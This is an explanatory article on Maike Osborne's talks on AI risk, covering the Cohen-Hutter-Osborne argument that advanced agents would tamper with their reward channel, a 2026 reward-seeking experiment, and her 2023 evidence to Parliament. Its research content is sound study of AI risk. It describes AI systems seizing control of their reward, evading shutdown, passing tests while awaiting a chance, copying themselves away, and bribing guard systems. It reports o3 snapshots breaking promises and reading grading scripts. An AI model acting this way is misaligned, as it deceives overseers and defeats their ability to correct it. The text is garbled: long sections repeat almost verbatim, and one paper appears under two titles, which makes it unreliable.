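# Maike Osborne's public talks on AI risk and governance since 2023

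## Osborne's work before 2023 and the argument about reward

Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford, where she leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with Robert Trager. Recordings and transcripts from before 2026 list her as Michael Osborne. In January 2023 she told a House of Commons committee that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could realistically threaten humanity, and she has since argued for regulation in talks, interviews and articles. Much of her argument concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

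Osborne's technical field is Bayesian machine learning, which starts from a stated degree of belief and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. Exeter College, Oxford, lists battery monitoring, pigeon navigation and self-driving cars among the uses of her algorithms. In 2016 she and her colleague Stephen Roberts founded Mind Foundry, which sells AI built on Bayesian methods. The University of Oxford's profile of her, *Meeting the needs of society with AI*, puts the company's staff at 76. It presents the Bayesian approach as more transparent, and so safer where the stakes are high. Osborne therefore has a commercial interest in AI, and rules that required transparency might well benefit her firm.

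Osborne first became widely known for a 2013 estimate, made with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. The estimate was about what machines could do and was not a forecast of unemployment. She and Frey reappraised the question in 2023, after generative AI had begun to write text and make images. At a 2015 event that the Future of Life Institute wrote up in *Policy Exchange* (2015), she added a figure of 35% for Britain. She spoke about work at that event, while another speaker, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might gather resources and resist being shut down.

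In December 2018 Osborne joined Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, both of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, on a University of Oxford podcast panel, *What does AI mean for the future of humanity* (2018), which discussed whether AI could pose an existential threat. Four years later she co-authored an argument that it could.

### The box and the camera

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does and learns to score higher. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne ask what a very capable system of this kind would do in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), published in *AI Magazine*. Michael Cohen was a doctoral student of Osborne's, and Marcus Hutter is a theorist of idealised learning machines. Cohen and Hutter retold the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial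 intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

Their example starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the picture, and the agent (the program that chooses actions) receives the result as its reward. The agent is not given a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

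After a while the agent has a long record of rewards, and two hypotheses fit that record. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees.

Bayesian inference shows why the agent can't use the record to decide between the two hypotheses. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for the box hypothesis and 0.1 for the camera hypothesis. To update, it multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the agent multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, and they stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however many rewards it receives.

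The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number the box shows or the number the camera sees. It puts a sheet of paper reading 0.8 in front of the lens while the box shows 0.4, and receives a reward of 0.8. The box hypothesis gave that result zero probability, so the agent rules it out. From then on, the best-scoring actions are those that keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever happens to the world. No such test could have favoured the box, because the reward physically arrives through the camera. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

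The argument generously assumes that the box measures perfectly, but the failure still happens because any measure has to reach the machine through some physical channel. Much of the writing about reward going wrong is instead about bad measures, such as the score in a boat-racing game where the agent collects points and never finishes the race. In an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said he disliked the usual term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would have solved the problem.

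Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that picks actions accordingly, though he didn't think it impossible. His answer is somewhat weaker now that language models follow written instructions well. But developers train them to do so partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grading process computes the reward, so there is still a reward channel.

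### Six assumptions

Whether a real system would go down this road depends on six assumptions, which Cohen took one at a time in the interview.

1. **The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does**, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that meets one new video game after another and plays each of them 50 times. To do well it has to guess early on what earns points, and check.
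2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty**, which includes working out what a piece of information is worth.
3. **It has no overwhelming prior bias towards the box hypothesis.** Cohen thinks a chess program would have one. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a story about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games. An agent that already has to model cameras and computers to do its job gets the camera hypothesis almost for free.
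4. **Testing is cheap.**
5. **Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward.** Cohen takes this to mean something close to taking over the world, and thinks that such a course probably exists if the agent has a rich enough range of actions.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.** The weaker opponent is us.

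A numerical example shows how the middle assumptions work together, and why the argument depends much more on the agent having a long future than on it thinking the camera hypothesis is likely. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of about 0.5 per step, that a test loses the agent at most one unit of reward, and that controlling the camera would earn 1 per step. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis one chance in a billion and has five steps left would gain about 0.0000000025 from the test on average, so it shouldn't run the test. An agent that gives it one chance in a hundred and has a million steps left would gain about 5,000.

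### From the camera to a conflict over energy

Researchers often call this kind of tampering "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) includes a short proof of when it earns more reward than doing the task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action always brings a reward of 1 by tampering with what the agent observes, and that doing the task brings at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. The agent values reward at each step at a fraction γ of reward at the step before. Tampering forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum possible because no reward exceeds 1. An agent that spends even its first step on the task gets at most *r* for that step and γ/(1 − γ) for all later steps, so its total is at least 1 − *r* lower. With γ at 0.99 and *r* at 0.9, tampering forever is worth 100, and starting with the task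 is worth at most 99.9.

The proof assumes that the tampering action is available and always works. In the real world, somebody would notice the tampering and shut the machine down, which is why Cohen and colleagues argue that a machine that cheats would become dangerous. A machine that only covered its camera would collect high rewards for a short time, but to collect them permanently it would have to stop people from interfering.

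The agent also has to protect the camera from everything else that might break it, including asteroids and cosmic rays. More energy can always make the camera a bit safer, and using energy doesn't reduce the reward. Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its probability of perfect reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If losing the camera meant losing all the reward, that improvement would be worth roughly 0.9 of a year's reward. The gain is small, but an agent with no other use for the energy would use any amount to get it. People need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Conversation that we would be competing with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", and that we would lose.

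One of the podcast's hosts wondered whether the camera mattered, since any agent with a goal might have reason to seize power so that nobody can get in its way. Cohen replied that it depends on what the agent has concluded about its reward. If the box is replaced with a person who types in how satisfied they are, an agent that is sure reward comes from the person's actual satisfaction has a good reason not to take over the world, because the person would hate it. That reason disappears if the agent has concluded that reward comes from the keystrokes. The other host asked why the machine wouldn't do something easier and edit its own memory so that the reward always reads 1. Cohen said it might, but people would still switch it off unless it had also secured the computer.

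Osborne's department publicised the result in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. In it, Cohen asked whether policymakers could write laws to ensure nobody ever deploys such agents.

### Which assumption each objection denies

The argument rests on assumptions, so the natural way to resist it is to reject one of them. Cohen himself has designed a pessimistic agent that, at least in theory, breaks the assumption of rational planning under uncertainty. It judges every plan by the worst result that any still-plausible hypothesis predicts. Because covering the camera is new, some plausible hypothesis will predict a bad result, so the agent leaves the camera alone. Cohen doubts that anyone would build such an agent by accident.

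The assumption that testing sacrifices little reward fails when the agent has a short horizon. If only the next hour's reward counts, an experiment uses up a large share of the available reward, and the agent has little time to take over the world. Cohen accepts this but notes that the agent might find a way to break the clock that ends the hour. Containment is meant to remove the possibility of lasting control. In one of his designs, the agent and its human operator share a sealed room, and reward stops counting when the door opens. The drawback is that the machine can only be useful through what the operator remembers and understands.

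One could also deny that the dangerous agent would win, hoping that other machines on our side would stop it. Cohen thinks these guards would accept a bribe, because the stronger agent would offer to secure maximum reward for them too and they would have no reason to refuse. That works if the guards also meet the earlier assumptions. A guard designed to be short-sighted or pessimistic might not take the offer, so I would not treat the reply as general.

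## Osborne's work before 2023 and the argument about reward

Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford, where she co-leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with Robert Trager. Recordings and transcripts from before 2026 list her as Michael Osborne. In January 2023 she told a House of Commons committee that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could realistically threaten humanity, and she has since argued for regulation in talks, interviews and articles. Much of her case concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

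Osborne works on Bayesian machine learning, which starts from a stated degree of belief and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. Exeter College, Oxford, lists battery monitoring, pigeon navigation and self-driving cars among the uses of her algorithms. In 2016 she and her colleague Stephen Roberts founded Mind Foundry, which sells AI built on such methods and has 76 staff, according to the University of Oxford's profile of her, *Meeting the needs of society with AI*. The profile presents the Bayesian approach as more transparent, and so safer where the stakes are high. Osborne therefore has a commercial interest in AI, and rules requiring transparency might well benefit her firm.

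Osborne first became widely known for estimating in 2013, with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. The estimate was about what machines could do and was not a forecast of unemployment. She and Frey reappraised the question in 2023, after generative AI had begun to write text and make images. At a 2015 event, which the Future of Life Institute wrote up in *Policy Exchange* (2015), she added a figure of 35% for Britain. She spoke about work at that event, while another speaker, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might gather resources and resist termination.

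In December 2018 Osborne joined Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI, on a University of Oxford podcast panel, *What does AI mean for the future of humanity* (2018), which discussed whether AI could pose an existential threat. Four years later she co-authored a paper arguing that it could.

### The box and the camera

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does, so that it learns to score higher. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne ask what a very capable system trained this way would do. Michael Cohen was a doctoral student of Osborne's, and Marcus Hutter is a theorist of idealised learning machines. Cohen and Hutter retold the paper for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial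 intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

Their example starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always right. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and sends it to the agent (the program that chooses actions) as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise the number, because it has no ready-made model of the world.

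The agent eventually has a long record of rewards that fits two hypotheses. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records.

Under Bayesian inference, the agent can't use its record to decide between the two hypotheses. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 for the box hypothesis and 0.1 for the camera hypothesis. To update, it multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the agent multiplies both probabilities by the same amount and they stay at 0.9 and 0.1, however many rewards it receives.

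The agent can test whether its reward depends on the box or the camera by putting a sheet of paper that reads 0.8 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The reward is 0.8. The box hypothesis gave that outcome no chance, so its probability falls to zero, and from then on the actions that score best are those that keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever happens to the world. No such test could have favoured the box, because the reward physically arrives through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

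The argument makes the generous assumption that the box is perfect, and the failure still happens because any measure has to reach the machine through some physical channel. A lot of other writing about reward going wrong is about bad measures, such as the score in a boat-racing game in which the agent collects points and neglects the race. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that he was not keen on the usual term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would have solved the problem.

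Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn an instruction like "make the world better" into a program that picks actions accordingly, though he didn't think it impossible. His answer is now somewhat dated, since language models follow written instructions well. But developers train them to do this partly through reinforcement learning, with a reward that some grading process computes, so there is still a channel through which the reward is delivered.

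### Six assumptions

Whether a real system would go down this road depends on six assumptions, which Cohen took one at a time in the interview.

1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that meets one new video game after another and plays each of them 50 times. To do well it has to guess early on what earns points, and check.
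2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes working out what a piece of information is worth.
3. It has no overwhelming prior bias towards the box hypothesis. Cohen thinks that a chess program would have one: "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a story about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games. An agent that already has to model cameras and computers to do its job gets the camera hypothesis at little extra cost.
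4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward. Cohen takes this to mean taking over the world, and thinks that such a course probably exists if the agent has a rich enough range of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. The weaker opponent here is humanity.

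If an agent has enough time left, the test can be worthwhile even when the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose that honest work earns about 0.5 reward per step, that a test loses at most one unit of reward, and that controlling the camera would earn 1 per step. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis one chance in a billion and has five steps left would gain about 0.0000000025 from the test on average, so it shouldn't run it. An agent that gives the hypothesis one chance in a hundred and has a million steps left would gain about 5,000.

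### From the camera to a conflict over energy

Researchers often call this kind of tampering "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) contains a short proof of when it beats doing the task. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action always brings a reward of 1 by tampering with what the agent observes, and that honest work brings at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. The agent values reward at each step at a fraction γ of reward at the step before. Tampering forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum possible because no single reward exceeds 1. An agent that does honest work on even the first step gets at most *r* for that step and γ/(1 − γ) for everything afterwards, so it falls short by at least 1 − *r*. If γ is 0.99 and *r* is 0.9, tampering forever is worth 100, while doing honest work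 on the first step is worth at most 99.9.

The proof assumes that the tampering action exists and always works. In the real world, somebody would notice and shut the machine down. Cohen and colleagues argue that this risk of shutdown makes a cheating machine dangerous. A machine that only covered its camera might collect high rewards for an afternoon, but to collect them permanently, it has to stop people from interfering.

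The agent also has to protect the camera from everything else that might break it, including asteroids and cosmic rays. More energy can always make the camera a bit safer, and the reward doesn't penalize using energy. Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its probability of perfect reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If losing the camera meant losing all of that reward, the improvement would be worth roughly 0.9 of a year's reward. An agent with no better use for the energy would use any amount of it for even that small gain. People need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Conversation that humanity would be competing with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", and would lose.

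One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the camera mattered to the argument, since any agent with a goal might have reason to seize power so that nobody can interfere. Cohen replied that it depends on what the agent has concluded about its reward. The box could be replaced with a person who types in how satisfied they are. An agent that is sure its reward comes from the person's actual satisfaction then has a good reason not to take over the world, because the person might hate it. If the agent has concluded that reward comes from the keystrokes, it disregards the person's feelings. The other host asked why the machine wouldn't take the easier route and rewrite its own code. Cohen said that it might fix its reward at the maximum that way, but people would still switch it off unless it had also secured the computer.

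Osborne's department publicised the result in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, where Cohen asked whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody ever deploys such agents.

### Which assumption each objection denies

The natural way to resist the argument is to deny one of its assumptions. Cohen himself has designed a pessimistic agent that, at least in theory, breaks the assumption of rational planning under uncertainty. The agent judges every plan by the worst result that any still-plausible hypothesis predicts. Because covering the camera is something new, some hypothesis will predict that it ends badly, so the agent leaves the camera alone. Cohen expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy the assumption, unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

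Short horizons undermine the assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting. If only the next hour's reward counts, an experiment uses up a large share of the available reward, and the agent has little time to take over the world. Cohen accepts this but notes that the agent might find a way to break the clock that ends the hour. Containment is meant to prevent the agent from gaining lasting control. In one of Cohen's designs, the agent and its human operator share a sealed room, and reward stops counting when the door opens. The drawback is that the agent can be useful only through what the operator understands and carries out of the room.

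Another objection to the claim that the dangerous agent would win is that other machines, on humanity's side, would stop it. Cohen thinks these guards would accept a bribe, because the stronger agent would offer to secure maximum reward for them too and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument holds only if the guards also meet the earlier assumptions. A guard designed to be short-sighted or pessimistic might well refuse.

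Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which the hosts of Hear This Idea put to Cohen. Turner argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computation led up to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits that get rubbish into bins, but the finished robot may not pursue reward itself. If it doesn't, it has no reason to form hypotheses about where reward comes from, and the first assumption fails. Humans seem to be an example, since they use contraception even though natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants.

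Cohen had two replies to Turner. First, an agent that does well at the string of new video games must treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and can interfere with that evidence, whatever one calls it. Second, to insist that a chess program simply aims to win at chess is to assume it has an enormous bias towards the box hypothesis. Turner would then be denying the third assumption, and would need to explain where a general-purpose machine would get such a bias. On evolution, Cohen said that it is slow and learns only from lives that people actually lead, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can also try out a policy in imagined situations.

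The video-game reply is persuasive for a machine that still sees a score while it works. It is weaker for language models as companies mostly run them today, because developers compute rewards during training and the model sees none in use. Cohen answers that a user's "perfect, that's great" could serve the same purpose, which seems possible, but such praise is a much less exact signal than a number on a screen. One objection to Turner is that language models are trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner has since granted this but kept his conclusion. By then, experiments could inform the disagreement.

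### The 2026 experiment on reward-seeking

In July 2026 a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The paper takes up the puzzle of the box and the camera from the point of view of researchers observing a model. A model's grader is the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards. To tell them apart, the researchers had to create a situation in which the two would behave differently.

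The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes changing a model's beliefs to test whether it sides with the grader. One copy of the model received further training on made-up memos, news articles and academic papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. A second copy received documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party liked, never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader. Each copy received about 9,200 documents, and the rival parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

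The models were four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The other parties' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uneven on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

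Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the team also tested the model's honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these roles are reversed. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

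| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it was falsely told that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

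Højmark and colleagues checked whether the later snapshot had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none that accounted for the change. They also ran the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The main weaknesses are in scope, because the evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run and most of the tasks were short programming tasks.

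The result bears mostly on the first and third assumptions of the 2022 argument. It counts against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to its grader, and it shows no overwhelming bias towards what the developers wanted. Some o3 snapshots also searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of runs on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. This is at least a crude inquiry into where reward comes from. The result doesn't refute Turner, because he claimed that reward would not become a system's main goal, and the researchers' definition includes models that please the grader as a means to some other end.

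The experiment also differs from the example of the sheet of paper in front of the lens. The researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader, and no model had to devise a test to find out what its reward depended on. Writing code that suits a grader leaves the grader in charge, whereas the agent in the 2022 paper takes control of the measuring device. The experiment did not test the last two assumptions, that lasting control is possible and that the machine would win it. Cohen had doubted that his argument would apply to weaker systems, because people would switch off any machine that did something that looked bad. The late o3 snapshot was one of those weaker systems, and it broke a promise in order to finish a coding task.

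## The evidence to Parliament in January 2023

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Osborne and Michael Cohen were the first witnesses to give oral evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI, Osborne by video and Cohen in person. In the transcript (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023), they agree about the danger of AI but mostly give different reasons for it.

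Cohen said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". Osborne spoke a few minutes later and began by endorsing everything he had said. When the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked her how realistic this bleak vision was, she said it was realistic because AI is an attempt to "bottle what makes humans special". If a technology captured that, she said, it would endanger us just as humans endangered the dodo and other species.

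Sailors helped wipe out the dodo without setting out to, by hunting it and bringing animals that ate its eggs. The comparison shows that a more capable species can be deadly without being hostile, but not how AI would come to do the same. Developers train their systems, whereas dodos had no influence over what sailors wanted. The 2022 argument about reward is an attempt to explain why training might fail to protect us, and Osborne adopted it when she endorsed Cohen.

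Press reports often mixed up the two witnesses, Osborne and Cohen. *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, attributed "kill everyone" to both researchers. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* gave Osborne a remark of Cohen's about machines outfoxing us geopolitically, and TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023) gave Cohen her remark about an arms race. These errors barely misrepresent her conclusion, since she had endorsed his. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* made a worse error by joining separate remarks, so that the arms race appears to be her reason for calling the bleak scenario realistic, when her actual reason was what AI might become able to do.

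### Osborne's own points

When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked about bias, Osborne said that biased data was part of the problem, and gave the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that preferred men to women with otherwise identical CVs. But she thought that perfect data wouldn't solve it, because AI pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". To illustrate this, she told the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a piece of steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in.

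Butler then asked how to stop people from putting all their confidence in AI. Osborne answered by describing "bionic duckweed", a name for the habit of waiting for a future technology to solve a present problem. An example is arguing against electrifying transport now because somebody will eventually engineer a weed that supplies limitless biofuel. She said that people often treat AI as this kind of magical solution, and that nobody yet knew how to fix most of AI's faults. The same warning would apply to anyone who expects a later invention to make advanced AI safe.

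She told the MPs that an AI arms race had already begun, both between the United States and China and among technology companies. As evidence of the race among companies, she said that Google had called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and had publicly said it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted when releasing AI tools. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said that "arms race" is a metaphor and asked what she literally meant. She replied that AI is a military technology, useful for controlling drones and interpreting satellite images, so the first country to master it might gain an enormous strategic advantage. Likewise, the first company to build a really sophisticated system might eliminate its competitors, and she worried that the technology might not stop at competitors.

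The military uses make the phrase literal, but the danger she described comes from cutting safety to stay ahead. Her one concrete example of that was a company under pressure from a chatbot. She gave the MPs no comparable example of a government doing so.

Osborne recommended the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious enough danger justifies action before anyone has proved it. She wanted to use regulation to rule out racing and "play for as much time as we can". Cohen thought superhuman AI had a small chance of arriving within five years and might not arrive for another 60, so he similarly wanted governments to prepare for the early date. Neither witness tried to estimate what would be lost by delaying, which a government would need to know before deciding how long to wait.

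Osborne took some hope from the fact that countries have regulated nuclear weapons for several decades, even though using them successfully would bring a strategic advantage. She said similar frameworks might be possible if everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous. The Independent and The Week both omitted the "if" and quoted her as saying outright that the dangers were comparable. Tangermann's *Oxford Scientists Warn AI Could Be More Deadly Than Nuclear Weapons* kept it. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* attributed the call for nuclear-style regulation to Cohen.

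The history of nuclear control is less encouraging than her remark suggests. Five countries already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty limited an arms race that was well under way. Nuclear weapons are also easier to monitor than AI, because inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count missiles, while anyone with the right files can copy a trained AI model.

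Osborne also told the committee that AI governance involves both normative questions, about which uses society should forbid, and technical questions, about how permitted systems must perform. The technical questions include whether a system has to explain its decisions, how well it must resist attack, and whether its makers must guarantee its performance. Her first example of a use to forbid was facial recognition by the police, which she said "should just be outlawed". When the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked why, she conceded that she had perhaps gone too far, but said a ban was at least worth considering because bias is so hard to remove. Her company, Mind Foundry, was working with the Scottish police to process case reports and link databases, which she presented as the right way to use AI in policing.

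### Cohen's dog, bear and proposed rule

A more careful owner could have corrected the Paris dog's behaviour by giving it steak only for rescuing children who had fallen in by themselves. Cohen's examples of a dog and a bear illustrate the harder problem from the 2022 paper, where the machine takes control of the reward. A dog in training does what its owner wants because that is how it gets treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. If someone went into the woods and tried to train a bear the same way, the bear would probably take the bag of treats by force.

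Both animals are trained the same way, but only one could overpower its trainer. Cohen argued that good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one would behave under the same training. *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee* (Mumby, 2023), an account from Osborne's college, attributes the treat cupboard example to her as well as the Paris dog. This conflates a badly chosen goal, which better instructions might fix, with a system seizing its reward, which they would not fix.

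Cohen thought that regulation could prevent this without stopping most AI. He argued that a system that only makes predictions has no plan to carry out, and that one trained to imitate a person would be no more likely to take over the world than that person. He therefore wanted rules for one class of algorithm, "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". Regulators would examine the design of the training algorithm, since he doubted that they could read a finished model's intentions from its internal workings. This would also avoid the need to define AI, which had no generally accepted definition.

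This is hard to reconcile with Osborne's advice to Clark at the start that AI should be governed application by application. A regulator who looks only at uses would examine a hiring tool and a medical tool separately, and could miss a general planning system whose danger doesn't depend on its intended use. Her normative questions would have to cover which designs to forbid as well as which uses. Cohen's boundary has also become harder to draw, because companies now use reinforcement learning to turn models first trained to predict human text into agents that carry out long tasks.

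### The MPs' objections

Bell compared the warnings to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would accidentally end the universe. Cohen agreed that the two look similar at first glance, but said that researchers had looked closely at the accelerator and found no cause for concern, whereas a closer look at planning algorithms had made the concern stronger. This answers the charge that all such fears are alike, but it doesn't show that the analysis of AI is as secure as the analysis of the accelerator. The accelerator analysis used well-tested physics, while Cohen's conclusion depends on assumptions about machines that did not yet exist.

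Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative, asked whether people could simply pull the plug. "Today, absolutely," said Cohen. But he said a system much smarter than people would presumably avoid raising suspicion while they could still switch it off, and might first copy itself to a computer that nobody knew about. Tangermann reported this exchange as Cohen urging people to keep the ability to pull the plug, which omits his point that doing so might no longer work. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked about testing whether a system behaves predictably. Cohen thought such tests could help in some settings but would not help much in ruling out a catastrophe, because a machine waiting for its chance would pass them.

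Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP with a background in biology, suggested using competition for resources. An AI needs electricity and maintenance, she said, so perhaps regulators could make it aware that it depends on people for both. Cohen doubted that anyone could write such a rule, and added that a sufficiently advanced system would start to worry about power failures without being told. On his account of reward, that worry would give the system a reason to take over the power supply.

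Bell also doubted that global rules would hold, since nobody would have to obey them. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that in fact kills everyone. Cohen argued that if every country understood what the button did, there would be no race to reach it.

The button example leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because everyone knows the button is certain to kill. Suppose instead that two countries disagree about the risk. Each values dominance at 1, being dominated at −1 and catastrophe at −10. Whichever presses first causes catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise gains dominance. If its rival holds back, a country can expect (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, from pressing and 0 from not pressing, so it will press if it thinks the risk is below about 9%. If it expects its rival to press, it does better by pressing first at any risk below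 100%, because catastrophe is equally likely whichever country presses. The countries would therefore need to agree that the risk is high, and each would need a way to check that the other was holding back.

### What the committee made of existential risk

That August the House of Commons committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The MPs listed twelve challenges for AI governance and put existential risk last, introducing it cautiously: "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life". They cited Osborne's nuclear comparison as a possible template and quoted Cohen's passage about the button in full, but noted that an inspection system like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. They also quoted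 Joelle Pineau of Meta, who thought that talk of superhuman AI left no room for discussing anything else.

Elsewhere in the interim report, the MPs warned against seeing AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Neither witness had said that AI would be sentient. Cohen's argument applies to a machine that plans and learns how its reward arrives, whether or not the machine feels anything.

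The committee reached a firmer view in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published in May 2024 shortly before a general election. The government had called existential risk "high impact but low probability", and the MPs judged that this "appears to be accurate". They gave no figure for the probability and did not respond to the argument about reward. One paragraph earlier, they had quoted a scientific report prepared for that month's AI summit in Seoul, which found no consensus among experts on how likely such risks were, so it is unclear why they accepted that the probability was low.

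The MPs advised regulators to concentrate on present harms and left existential risk mainly to the national security agencies, with support from the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. They suggested that countries could discuss the risk at international summits if it seemed more acute. They were unconvinced that a global regime for AI was "either realistic or desirable", rejecting the hope that Osborne had drawn from the example of nuclear weapons.

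The committee recommended more testing of the outputs of AI systems that cannot explain their decisions. That would help with biased hiring tools and faulty medical software. But Cohen had told the MPs that such testing would not help much against a catastrophe, and they didn't address his reason. They announced the report under the title *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, stressing testing and leaving out existential risk.

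### Osborne's forecasts against the record

Osborne told the MPs that predicting the future of AI is "a mug's game", but she made several statements that can now be checked against events. She said that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". For example, ChatGPT couldn't work out how to join two pieces of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do. This was a fair description of AI in January 2023. She also thought that AI might match or far exceed people this century, though not immediately.

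"Very far" no longer fits, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The Decoder reported the result that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The disproof also counts against Osborne's expectation that AI would take on routine work well before creative work.

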